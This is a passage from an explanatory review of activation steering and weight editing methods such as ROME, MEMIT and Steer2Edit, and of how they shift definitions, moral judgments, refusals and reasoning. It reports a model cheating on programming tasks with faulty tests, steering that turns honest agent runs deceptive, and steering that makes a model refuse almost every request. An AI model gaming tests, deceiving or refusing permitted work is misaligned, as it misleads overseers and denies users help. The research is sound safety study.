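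For 43% to 50% of the significant effects, most of the effect came from something other than elaboration. It was also less important for the core safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, where elaboration accounted for just over 40% of the squared size of the significant effects.

The matrix's accuracy depends on the model that rated the texts. A second judge, from the Qwen family, agreed with it closely (rank correlation 0.93). One of the researchers also rated 20 examples for each of 15 behaviours, starting from drafts written by a language model. The judge met the researchers' standard of agreement on only four behaviours, including detecting harmful intent, where agreement was perfect.

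### When two behaviours affect each other in opposite ways

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards the disclosure of uncertainty made it less thorough. Across the three models, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other (39, 95 and 53 pairs). When the researchers repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, both effects kept their signs in both halves for 95% to 100% of these pairs.

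These pairs defeat any prediction based on how similar two directions are. A similarity measure gives the same result in either order, as the cosine does:

cos(v(A), v(B)) = cos(v(B), v(A))

A similarity score between A and B is the same in either order, so a rule that uses it to predict that A increases B must also predict that B increases A. If one effect is positive and the other negative, the rule gets exactly one of them wrong. This limitation applies to both the dot product v·u and distance on the circle of values.

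Later layers can produce such a pair even when the two directions are at right angles. Suppose the direction for thoroughness is A = (1, 0), the direction for disclosure of uncertainty is B = (0, 1), and the later layers turn any vector (x, y) into (x − y, x + y). Adding A then adds (1, 1) to the later activations, which raises the reading for B by 1. Adding B adds (−1, 1), which lowers the reading for A by 1. Judging by the cosine between A and B, which is 0, we would have expected no effect in either case.

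In the actual models, the cosine explained about 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours held out of the fit. The best of several refinements explained 23%, but the best refinement differed between models, and an editor would need the measured matrix to know which to use. Similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict the effect on refusal either.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

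Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour differently from the measured behaviour. It uses 1,288 to 2,039 texts that the model wrote without steering, and the judge's ratings of them.

For each behaviour j, they trained a probe r(j), a vector whose dot product with the activations at a later layer predicts the judge's rating. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activations from those at the layer where the editor adds the vector. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, it predicts layer 20 from layer 16. The forecast carries the steering vector v(i) through W and reads it with the probe:

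predicted effect of i on j = (W·v(i))·r(j)

In the two-dimensional example, W maps (x, y) to (x − y, x + y), so the forecast would get both signs right. The forecast also works for behaviours that the model shows in ordinary text but that nobody has managed to steer, because it needs only a probe for the behaviour being measured.

The researchers tested the forecast only on behaviours that their probes could recognise reliably and whose measured effects they had held back. For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, they checked whether each behaviour rose or fell as predicted. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time.

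| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct direction, cosine | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation for newly steered behaviours, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation for newly steered behaviours, cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The forecast was clearly better than the cosine at ranking the side effects of a new edit, but its advantage at predicting their direction was small enough to be chance. This is compatible with the argument against similarity measures, because pairs with opposite signs are a minority and a symmetric rule such as the cosine can be right about most of the others.

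The forecast also misses most of the largest side effects. The flagged tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the pairs whose measured effects were in the top tenth, although the forecast predicted the direction of 90% to 97% of those correctly. The size of an effect depends mostly on how easily the measured behaviour changes. If an editor already has measurements from other edits, a list of the behaviours that usually change most is a better guide to size. The hospital's engineer could use the forecast to choose which behaviours to test first, but not to skip the others.

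### Different side effects in different models

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) studied fewer behaviours but used established tests for them. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods to reduce two kinds of hallucination and two kinds of bias, and to suppress refusal as a test of robustness. They then measured the effects with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including flattery, moral judgment, political views and reasoning.

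Two formulas summarise the results. If y is the score before steering and y' the score after it, then

effectiveness = (y' − y) / (1 − y), averaged over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y' − y)² over all other datasets)

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes in scores outside the target, so improvements count too. This is a broader use of the word than in the study of grammar and prices. If three other scores change by 0, +3 and −6 percentage points, entanglement is √((0 + 9 + 36) / 3) ≈ 3.9 points.

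Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, and normative judgments, such as moral and political ones, changed most. Scores in these areas changed by an average of more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 points in the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points. Because these tests use short prompts, Siu and colleagues also tested reasoning about long documents and again found little change.

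The averages hide large differences between models, so a side effect measured in one model is weak evidence about another. All five methods for reducing hallucinations worked in Llama and Qwen, but four of them slightly increased hallucinations in Gemma. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Hallucination steering shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Suppressing refusal severely damaged moral judgment in Llama but hardly affected it in Qwen.

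The method also mattered, even with the same aim and model. In Llama, two methods reduced unsupported factual claims by similar amounts, but one also reduced contradictions of the supplied text while the other increased them. Results were more consistent within the Qwen family, where social behaviours were the most sensitive to suppressing refusal in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

### Can calibration make steering precise?

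Some of these side effects may come from steering too often or too strongly, since always adding the vector changes even texts where nothing is wrong. Most of those texts should stay unchanged if an editor adds the vector only when the activations show the unwanted behaviour, and only as strongly as needed.

Activation capping does this by setting an upper limit τ on the reading along a direction:

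h' = h − max(0, h·v − τ)·v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2, a text with h = (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6, so the cap subtracts 0.6·v and leaves (2.64, 0.52), which has a reading of 2. The cap doesn't change the activation of a text with a reading of 1.4.

Meek and colleagues capped activations along the reward-hacking direction in Qwen3.5-27B. Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of programming tasks with faulty tests and solved 75% of ordinary ones. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant change in the share of ordinary tasks solved. Capping also changed the activations less than plain addition did.

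The best result in the study came from simply adding a vector trained for the purpose to the activations. Cheating fell to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the ordinary tasks. A prompt with written principles against cheating reduced it to 2%. Capping changed the activations less, but these results don't show that it disturbed the model's behaviour less.

The reward-hacking direction also affected honesty in fiction. Meek and colleagues added it, uncapped, while the model wrote short stories in which the main character would lose something by telling the truth. Adding the direction made the characters lie more often, and subtracting it made them lie somewhat less. This effect might suit someone who wants a generally honest model, but not someone using the model to write a novel.

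Evidence from steering against harm is more favourable to calibration. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted activations into 800 recurring patterns and identified those more common in harmful responses. When such a pattern appeared, they turned the activations towards the nearest pattern associated with safe responses. The table compares this selective edit with two ways of adding a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B.

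| Edit | Harmful answers, where the original answer was harmful | Refusals, where the original answer was safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 24.8% |
| Refusal direction added to every prompt | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Refusal direction added only to some prompts | 27.8% | 49.0% |
| Selective edit of harmful patterns | 30.6% | 25.4% |

Adding the refusal direction everywhere stopped all the harmful answers, but the model refused almost everything. The selective edit hardly changed refusals where the original answer had been safe, but it let through nearly a third of the harmful answers. Garg and colleagues found the same small change in refusals across three models and two datasets. They also checked text quality, and the edit missed one of their four limits in three of the six model-dataset combinations.

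Siu and colleagues tested two simpler forms of calibration. The first discards any setting that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. The second steers only on prompts that resemble those the edit is meant for. For refusal, this was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. For bias, it steered too many prompts, because ordinary instructions looked too much like the bias questions. When used to reduce hallucinations in Llama, it still made the model more biased, less moral and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

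Selective steering also depends on the accuracy of the detector that triggers it. In the agent experiment, 13 honest runs turned deceptive because the detector wrongly flagged them and triggered the steering.

A more basic limit is that lowering the steering strength reduces the intended effect along with the side effects. Ong and colleagues had already calibrated the strength separately for every behaviour, and a third to a half of the pairs in the cross-effect matrix still affected each other. Their calibration only kept the text fluent, so an editor could choose a lower strength. But the effects grew almost in proportion to the strength, so halving it would roughly halve both the gain in honesty and each side effect.

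Selective steering avoids this trade-off in texts where it isn't applied. If the hospital's engineer steers only when the model is about to invent a database entry, the model's answers about insulin storage stay the same. When the engineer does steer, whatever else the honesty vector contains still affects the answer. The model may then be briefer or less thorough when a pharmacist needs to know what it couldn't find.

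## Rewriting a definition in the weights

Unlike the effect of steering, a new definition of *harmful* written into the weights lasts until someone reverses it. Most methods for making such edits come from research on editing facts, such as which city a building is in. Researchers later tried them on definitions and moral judgments.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. They ran the model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with *Seattle*. In the first run they recorded the activations. In the second they added random noise to the input vectors of *Space Needle*, which obscured the building's name. In the third they kept the noise but restored one activation vector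 to its value from the first run. If restoring that vector brings *Seattle* back, the model's recall depends on it.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

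### The ROME update

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix W in one of these feed-forward steps. It treats W as a store that turns each key k, a vector representing a subject, into a value v, a vector representing what the model knows about that subject (Wk ≈ v). To redefine *harmful*, the engineer would proceed in three steps:

1. **Find the key k\*.** Run the model on short random texts that end in *harmful*, record the vectors that enter W at the word's last token, and average them. Meng and colleagues used 50 such texts.
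2. **Find the value v\*.** Search for the vector that makes the new definition most probable after "The definition of harmful is" when it replaces W's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "harmful is a", to protect the rest of what it knows about the word.
3. **Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*:**

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

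The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. It shows which directions are most common among ordinary keys. The vector Λ is the difference between the wanted value and the current one, scaled so that W'k\* is exactly v\*. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, the formula gives the one that changes the values of ordinary keys least, measured by squared error. The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one and can only move W's output along Λ, whatever the input.

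In a two-dimensional example, let W return every key unchanged, and suppose that ordinary text has produced the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. C then has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the key for *harmful* be (1, 1), so its current value is also (1, 1), and let the new definition require the value (1, 6). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), the denominator is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and Λ = (0, 5) / 1.25 = (0, 4). Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between the rows:

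W' = [1, 0; 0, 1] + [0, 0; 1, 4] = [1, 0; 1, 5]

For the key (1, 1), the new matrix returns (1, 6), as intended. The value for the common key (1, 0) changes by 1, and the value for the rare key (0, 1) changes by 4. Without C, both would change by 2.5, and the total squared error over the five ordinary texts would be 31.25 instead of 20.

The example also shows how an edit to one word affects others. If *dangerous* has the key (0.8, 1), its value changes by 4 × (0.25 × 0.8 + 1) = 4.8, almost as much as the change of 5 for *harmful*. The engineer might welcome that, but *harmless* could have a similar key, and then its meaning would shift too.

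Meng and colleagues tested ROME by editing false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", into GPT-2 XL. After each edit, the model almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false statements just as reliably, but it lowered the figure for related subjects to 40.4%.

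ROME edits one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark doesn't teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Newer methods such as AlphaEdit allow only weight changes that should leave other stored knowledge intact.

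### A new definition and the old cases

The first benchmark for editing definitions was ConceptEdit, which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. It contains 452 concepts, such as *publisher* and *skyscraper*, and 8,767 instances of them. Each edit gives a concept the definition of another one. A *publisher*, for example, might become a "very tall building". The researchers scored four models on these measures:

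- Reliability is how accurately the model predicts the new definition, token by token.
- Generalization is the same accuracy when the prompt asks for the definition in other words.
- Locality is the share of answers about unrelated concepts that stay the same.
- Instance change shows whether former instances leave the category. The model says before and after the edit whether, say, Victoria University Press is a publisher, and the score is the fall in the share of "yes" answers.

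Because the new definitions belong to different concepts, instance change should be close to 100%. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when the new definition came from the same broad class of concepts.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 89.60% | 84.53% | 0.66% |
| ROME | 92.46% | 70.92% | 92.75% | 32.74% |
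| MEMIT | 91.18% | 78.47% | 89.89% | 30.75% |
| Definition in the prompt | 89.20% | 87.38% | 76.92% | 3.76% |

After fine-tuning, the model repeats the new definition perfectly but still sorts cases by the old one. ROME had the highest instance change of the methods here, yet it left about two thirds of the cases as they were. In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning again reached 100% reliability with zero instance change, while ROME's instance change was 10.62%. The hospital's model failed in the same way in the invented test described earlier.

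Weak learning of the new definition doesn't explain the result. Wang and colleagues also had the edited models write definitions freely, then had GPT-4 judge whether each text was closer to the old definition or the new one. Fine-tuning did best on this test too, with 366 texts closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old.

This may be because models compute definitions and category membership in different places. When Wang and colleagues repeated the noise-and-restore experiment for *publisher*, the link between an instance and its concept depended strongly on attention in roughly the first ten layers. ROME and MEMIT, however, change only feed-forward steps. The researchers examined few concepts this way, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

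Instance change is also an incomplete test of a new meaning. It measures whether the model stops classifying publishing houses as publishers, but not whether it starts classifying tall buildings as publishers, so a model damaged enough to answer "no" to every question would get a perfect score.

All 452 concepts were concrete. Wang and colleagues left abstract concepts, such as rules and emotions, to later work, so we can't infer from these figures how editing *harmful* or *honest* would turn out. The boundaries of a value-laden word are less clear than those of *publisher*, which would make it harder even to say which cases should change.

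### Editing one concept after another

A hospital that revises its definitions every few months would edit the same model repeatedly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, used ROME to apply up to 200 ConceptEdit definitions to LLaMA-2-7B one after another. They tested the model only at the end of each series, so a low score can mean that later edits overwrote earlier ones.

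| Edits | New definitions recalled | Unrelated answers unchanged | Instance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.15% | 35.68% | 25% |
| 50 | 55.42% | 19.94% | 12% |
| 100 | 28.25% | 5.68% | 10% |
| 200 | 10.14% | 5.31% | −8.99% |

Concept edits degraded the model faster than factual edits. ROME's results were still fairly good after 100 factual edits, but after 100 concept edits both the definitions and the model's general abilities had largely collapsed. The negative figure in the last row means that the model assigned more instances to the old category after editing than before.

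Ma and colleagues trace the damage to the edited matrix becoming more sensitive to small changes in its input, and propose a correction that shrinks the largest parts of the accumulated update. With this correction, the model still recalled 35.82% of the definitions after 200 edits, and 46.65% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Instance change was 32%, higher than after 20 edits, although the model recalled far fewer definitions. Some of that change probably came from damage to the old categories rather than adoption of the new ones.

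Newer methods withstand far longer series of edits, but most of the evidence still concerns facts. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 factual edits without a loss on other tasks by stopping each edit early and limiting the growth of the edited matrix. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the longest-lasting editing methods share a step that rescales each update using running statistics from earlier edits. Performance collapsed immediately when they removed this step, which could even let early edits help later ones succeed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a method that makes a sequence of edits equivalent to one large batch and also preserved language understanding over 10,000 factual edits. Some other recent methods could still deteriorate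 after thousands of edits.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a comparable test for concepts. Its method multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, whereas ROME adds an update to the matrix. After 4,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, including edits from ConceptEdit, the models retained more of the edited knowledge than with earlier methods. But fine-tuning already retained a definition well after a single edit, so retaining definitions over a longer series of edits doesn't solve the problem of the old cases.

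### Calling cheating creative

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested weight edits on moral judgments. Each of their more than 1,200 edits replaces the usual judgment of an action with an unusual one. For example, one edit is meant to make the model say that cheating on an exam illustrates "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The judgments come from four ethical theories. Ripa and Davies chose counterintuitive judgments to make the test hard.

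They edited GPT-2 XL and checked whether it still produced the new judgment when they reworded the action ("bending the rules during an exam") or the verb ("exemplifies" for "demonstrates"). LoRA, one of the methods in the table, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
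| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Examples in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ROME scored 0.27 on this test but 96.4% on rephrased facts in the same model. The two tests score answers differently, but the gap is probably mainly due to the key the model computes. A rephrased question about Pierre Curie usually still contains his name, so the model computes much the same key. An action has no fixed name, so "bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key from "cheating on an exam", and the edit doesn't take effect.

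Ripa and Davies suggest that models may spread moral reasoning over more parameters than factual knowledge, which would favour LoRA. The change of key explains ROME's result without this assumption. Either way, if the engineer in the hospital example attaches a new judgment to the phrase "asking about a toxic dose", a pharmacist who asks how much paracetamol damages the liver may still get the old judgment.

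Ripa and Davies measured only tiny side effects, but their test was weak. Every method got the same perfect score on the usual locality measure, so they measured how much the probability of a judgment changed for similar actions. The average change was 0.0027 or less for every method. But a word with a probability of 0.0001 could become ten times as likely and change by only 0.0009. Ripa and Davies also call their locality prompts limited.

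Each of these edits also changes only one judgment that uses a value-laden word, without redefining the word. A model edited to label cheating as creative may still define *dishonesty* as before and apply it to every other lie. Making a new standard apply everywhere would take many such edits or one that generalises.

### One edit, many moral judgments

A moral edit can also generalise too far. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) edited language models that act as agents, and distinguished edits to conduct from edits to judgment. An edit to conduct changes what the model does in a given situation. In a discussion of a group project, for example, it could make the model give its teammates credit instead of exaggerating its own part. An edit to judgment changes whether the model calls a given act right or wrong.

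Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets. Its three tiers cover everyday social norms, fairly clear moral decisions, and dilemmas such as a family's request to end a dying patient's life. The researchers edited conduct using the scenarios with explicit choices of action, and edited judgments using the rest. They tested nine open-weight models and 20 proprietary ones.

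ROME and a form of fine-tuning were both highly effective at making a model's conduct better or worse in the edited scenario itself. For the proprietary models, Huang and colleagues put the desired behaviour in the prompt instead, which worked much better for good conduct than for bad. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted harmful instructions better than the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. All of these models are now several generations old, and the result concerns prompts, so it doesn't show that newer models would resist a change to their weights.

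Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and tested the model on other scenarios. Moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the accepted moral label, changed substantially in all three tiers. Whether the edit targeted conduct or judgment made little difference. Editing affected answers to questions about justice and virtue the most and answers to questions about duties the least.

General knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. In Llama-3-8B, the average change on each of four standard tests was at most 1.2 percentage points. One of the four results is weak evidence, because the model's reported score on school mathematics problems before editing was 99.6%, which is implausibly high for this model. The other three still show that an editor who tested only general knowledge and reasoning for side effects could miss a broad change in moral answers.

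It is less clear that the edit changed the model's morality. Huang and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, so a model that gave the same verdict on every act would score about 50%. An edit that only made the word *acceptable* more likely would therefore lower moral accuracy everywhere, even if the model still represented right and wrong in the same way. Asking both whether each act is wrong and whether it is acceptable would help separate the two explanations, much as the reply inversion task separates harm from refusal.

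Still, one moral edit spread to scenarios it was never meant to affect, whereas in ConceptEdit a new definition of *publisher* mostly failed to carry over to individual publishers. The keys may again partly explain the difference. ROME takes its key from the end of the edited phrase, and the ends of two scenario descriptions may have more in common than the names of two concepts. If so, whoever makes a moral edit has little control over how far it spreads, and has to measure the spread by testing the model on moral questions the edit should not affect.

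### Turning a steering direction into a weight change

ROME starts from a word or phrase and a desired answer. An editor can also start from a steering direction and write its effect into the weights. For directional ablation the conversion is exact, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) shows. If a matrix W turns an input z into an output Wz that the layer adds to the activations, then removing the part along a unit vector v gives

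Wz − v(vᵀWz) = (W − vvᵀW)z

The editor can therefore replace W with W' = W − vvᵀW and needs no steering software. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and W returns its input unchanged, W' is [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]. It turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), the same result as the ablation in the earlier example. The editor has to change every matrix that writes to the activations, because any unedited one could put the direction back.

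Adding a vector can't be converted this way. A matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output, while steering would turn it into a·v, so no change to W can reproduce the addition for every input. The addition needs a separate stored constant, which many models' layers don't have. *WAQS* (2026), however, describes a form of steering that depends on the input and can still be folded into the weights.

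Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use the steering vector to decide which parts of the model to change. They examine every attention head and every feed-forward neuron separately. For a component with matrix W and average input μ, the score

g = cos(v, Wμ)

shows whether the component usually pushes the activations along v (positive), against it (negative) or neither (near 0). Each component then receives the update

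ΔW = λ·v·kᵀ

where v has length 1 and k is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. Like ROME's update, this is one column multiplied by one row. The difference is in what triggers it. ROME's row responds to the key of a particular word, whereas k responds to whatever inputs already made the component write along v.

The strength λ depends on g and two settings, ρ and α:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

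With ρ = 1 and α = 0.5, a component with g = 0.7 gets a strength of 0.4 and one with g = −0.6 gets −0.2. A component with g = 0.3 stays unchanged because the absolute value of its score is below the threshold of 0.5. The edit strengthens components that strongly favour the direction, weakens those that strongly oppose it and leaves the rest unchanged.

Sun and colleagues compared these edits with three steering methods at equal performance on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. On average, the edits did 17.2% better than the best steering method on safety, measured by how often a model refused harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards. They did 9.8% better on truthfulness, measured by whether the model ranked a true answer above a plausible false one. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters. On one of them, a simple steering method did almost as well as the edits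 on safety.

These comparisons don't settle whether the edits have fewer side effects on other values. Siu and colleagues found that steering changed social behaviour and moral judgments most and hardly changed reasoning scores. Sun and colleagues held scores of that kind equal and, apart from a check for needless refusals, did not focus on social behaviour or moral judgments.

The edits for safety and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those that shortened the model's reasoning were spread over many feed-forward neurons. ROME, which was built to edit facts, changes only feed-forward layers. If safety and honesty depend largely on attention heads, that would be another reason to doubt that ROME can redefine *harmful*.

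A steering vector can also approximate a trained weight change. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses this approximation because weight changes for different behaviours combine more reliably than ordinary steering vectors do. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) derives weight updates from prompts and places prompts, activation vectors and weights on a "parametric continuum".

Steering and weight editing can change a meaning in the same way. Ablating a direction at every layer produces the same activations as the equivalent weight edit, so the side effects are the same, though steering is easier to undo.

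The engineer therefore has a reason to test an ablation as steering before writing it into the weights. An edit made with Steer2Edit needs its own tests, because the method uses the steering vector as a guide and doesn't reproduce the effect of adding that vector.

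## What the edits do to reasoning

Suppose the hospital redefines *honest* so that a report is honest only if it omits nothing important. Under a standing rule, every report that isn't honest goes back to its author. A nurse then files a report that is true in every sentence but doesn't mention that the patient received the medicine an hour late. Does the report go back?

The right answer takes two steps. The report leaves out something important, so it isn't honest in the new sense, and the rule therefore requires sending it back. An edited model can fail because the edit has damaged its reasoning in general, in which case it will also make mistakes about a rule for unsigned reports. Or it can reason as well as before but use the old meaning in the first step, and conclude that a report without a false sentence may stay. It can also give the right answer for a reason that its written reasoning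 doesn't mention. For example, the edit may have made it stricter, so that it would send back any report.

None of the studies described here redefined a value word and then tested the model's reasoning. The evidence comes from editing facts, steering along directions for emotions and steering other behaviours, so any conclusion about redefining *honest* is an inference. The closest evidence comes from single edits to moral judgments, which hardly changed reasoning scores.

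### How much ability steering costs

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found a feature that made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse requests. When they held it at a high value on every prompt, correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.50% to 69.98%, and to 35.56% at a stronger setting. They found no refusals in any of these tests, so refusals don't explain the drop. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy also lowered the scores, so the loss wasn't specific to safety.

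These results don't show whether weaker steering could have changed the behaviour with less loss of ability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) first set a limit on the loss of ability, then looked for the most effective steering within it. Raj calls the result a behaviour-capability frontier.

The study, published in November 2026, used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Raj steered each one towards and away from seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal, making up facts and accepting correction or shutdown. The directions were differences of means, computed from pairs of opposite answers. For each behaviour, Raj picked the layer where steering had the largest effect, tried four strengths each way, and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, a set of science questions and a test of everyday common sense. A strength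 a was acceptable if

C(a) ≥ −ε

where C(a) is the worst of the three changes in accuracy and ε is the budget, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj used the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each change. If the lower ends are −0.4, −1.2 and −2.6 points, for example, C(a) is −2.6, and the strength fits the 3-point budget but not the 1-point budget.

Raj chose the acceptable strength that changed the behaviour most, or no steering if no other strength was acceptable. Raj then tested these choices on new questions without changing them. Each budget has 56 cases, one for each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions.

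| Budget | Cases in which Raj chose to steer | Cases that passed on new questions | Share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

To pass, a setting had to change the behaviour and keep all three accuracies within the budget. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only nine stayed within the budget. Some of the others may have lowered accuracy by less than a point, since a cautious estimate from 1,500 questions can exceed such a tight limit by chance. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 points added only three usable cases.

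Raj also compared the 109 different settings with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors that disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts equally. The real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of control had almost no effect. These results show that the change in behaviour was specific to the direction, but not whether the loss of ability was, because Raj measured only behaviour in the controls.

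The usable range of steering strengths was narrower on tests that the budget didn't cover. With the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points. Raj used only 64 of its problems, so the results for individual settings are noisy, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.63%, and stronger steering raised it more. Accuracy probably fell more in mathematics because a multiple-choice answer takes one token, whereas a worked solution takes many, with steering acting on each token and any wrong step able to cause later errors.

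Siu and colleagues found little change in reasoning, even about long documents. But they discarded settings that disturbed ordinary predictions. Raj's procedure instead searches for the largest change in behaviour that the budget allows, so it tends to use the whole budget. The hospital's engineer could therefore get either result with the same direction, depending on how strongly they steer.

Steering that worked on multiple-choice questions could also fail in free text. When Raj steered against made-up facts, the average score a judge model gave for making things up rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, about the same as when Raj steered towards them. When steered away from refusal, Llama 3.1 did not finish its answers to 7 of 24 prompts, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

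### Why a small weight edit might do wide damage

A weight edit such as ROME changes one matrix slightly, yet a series of such edits can ruin a model. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation with three premises:

1. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others.
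2. A single edit shifts the activations so little that a linear approximation describes the shift well.
3. Over a short series of edits, the main directions of variation stay roughly the same.

Let s(k) be the typical size of the activations along direction k before the edit, and c(k) the shift that the edit causes along it. The relative change is

R(k) = |c(k)| / s(k)

Suppose an edit shifts the activations by 0.1 along each of two directions. If the typical size is 10 along the first and 0.01 along the second, the shift is a negligible 1% of the usual signal in the first and ten times the usual signal in the second. If a hundred such edits all push the same way, the relative changes are a hundred times as large.

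In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues found that the activations varied about 40 million times as much along the strongest direction as along the weakest. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the largest relative changes were in the weak directions. Even a single edit often caused changes larger than the typical signal in many directions.

This follows almost from the definition, since dividing by a small number gives a large one. It is harder to tell whether later layers use the weak directions. If they don't, a tenfold change in those directions does no harm. Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions can change how activations are positioned relative to one another, which later layers do depend on. Their argument doesn't assume that the weak directions carry meaning.

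The distortion was compared with the model's behaviour as edits accumulated. With ROME, larger relative changes went with fewer successful edits (rank correlation −0.86) and more damage to unrelated answers (−0.91). But the distortion and the behavioural problems would both grow with the number of edits even if neither caused the other. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect stored knowledge, showed no significant correlation.

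The effect on reasoning also depended on the method. The researchers edited facts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, then tested it on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. With ROME, average accuracy fell by 2.74 points after 10 edits and was close to zero after 100. MEND, an older method, reduced accuracy to zero within 10 edits. With AlphaEdit, accuracy was almost unchanged after 100 edits.

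AlphaEdit and the 10,000 factual edits that Gupta and colleagues made did less harm than we would expect if weak directions made every weight edit dangerous. The third premise also fails in a long series of edits, because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the damage worse, but their formula no longer applies. They call their account a "falsifiable hypothesis" and don't reject weight editing altogether. For the hospital, redefining *honest* once is a much smaller risk to general reasoning than redefining it every month.

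### Ripple effects

An edited model may keep its general ability but still fail to use the edit when it reasons. An edit's ripple effects are the changes it causes, or should cause, in related knowledge. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the US president to Donald Trump in a model. The first lady is the president's spouse, so the model should now name Melania Trump as first lady, but it may still name Jill Biden.

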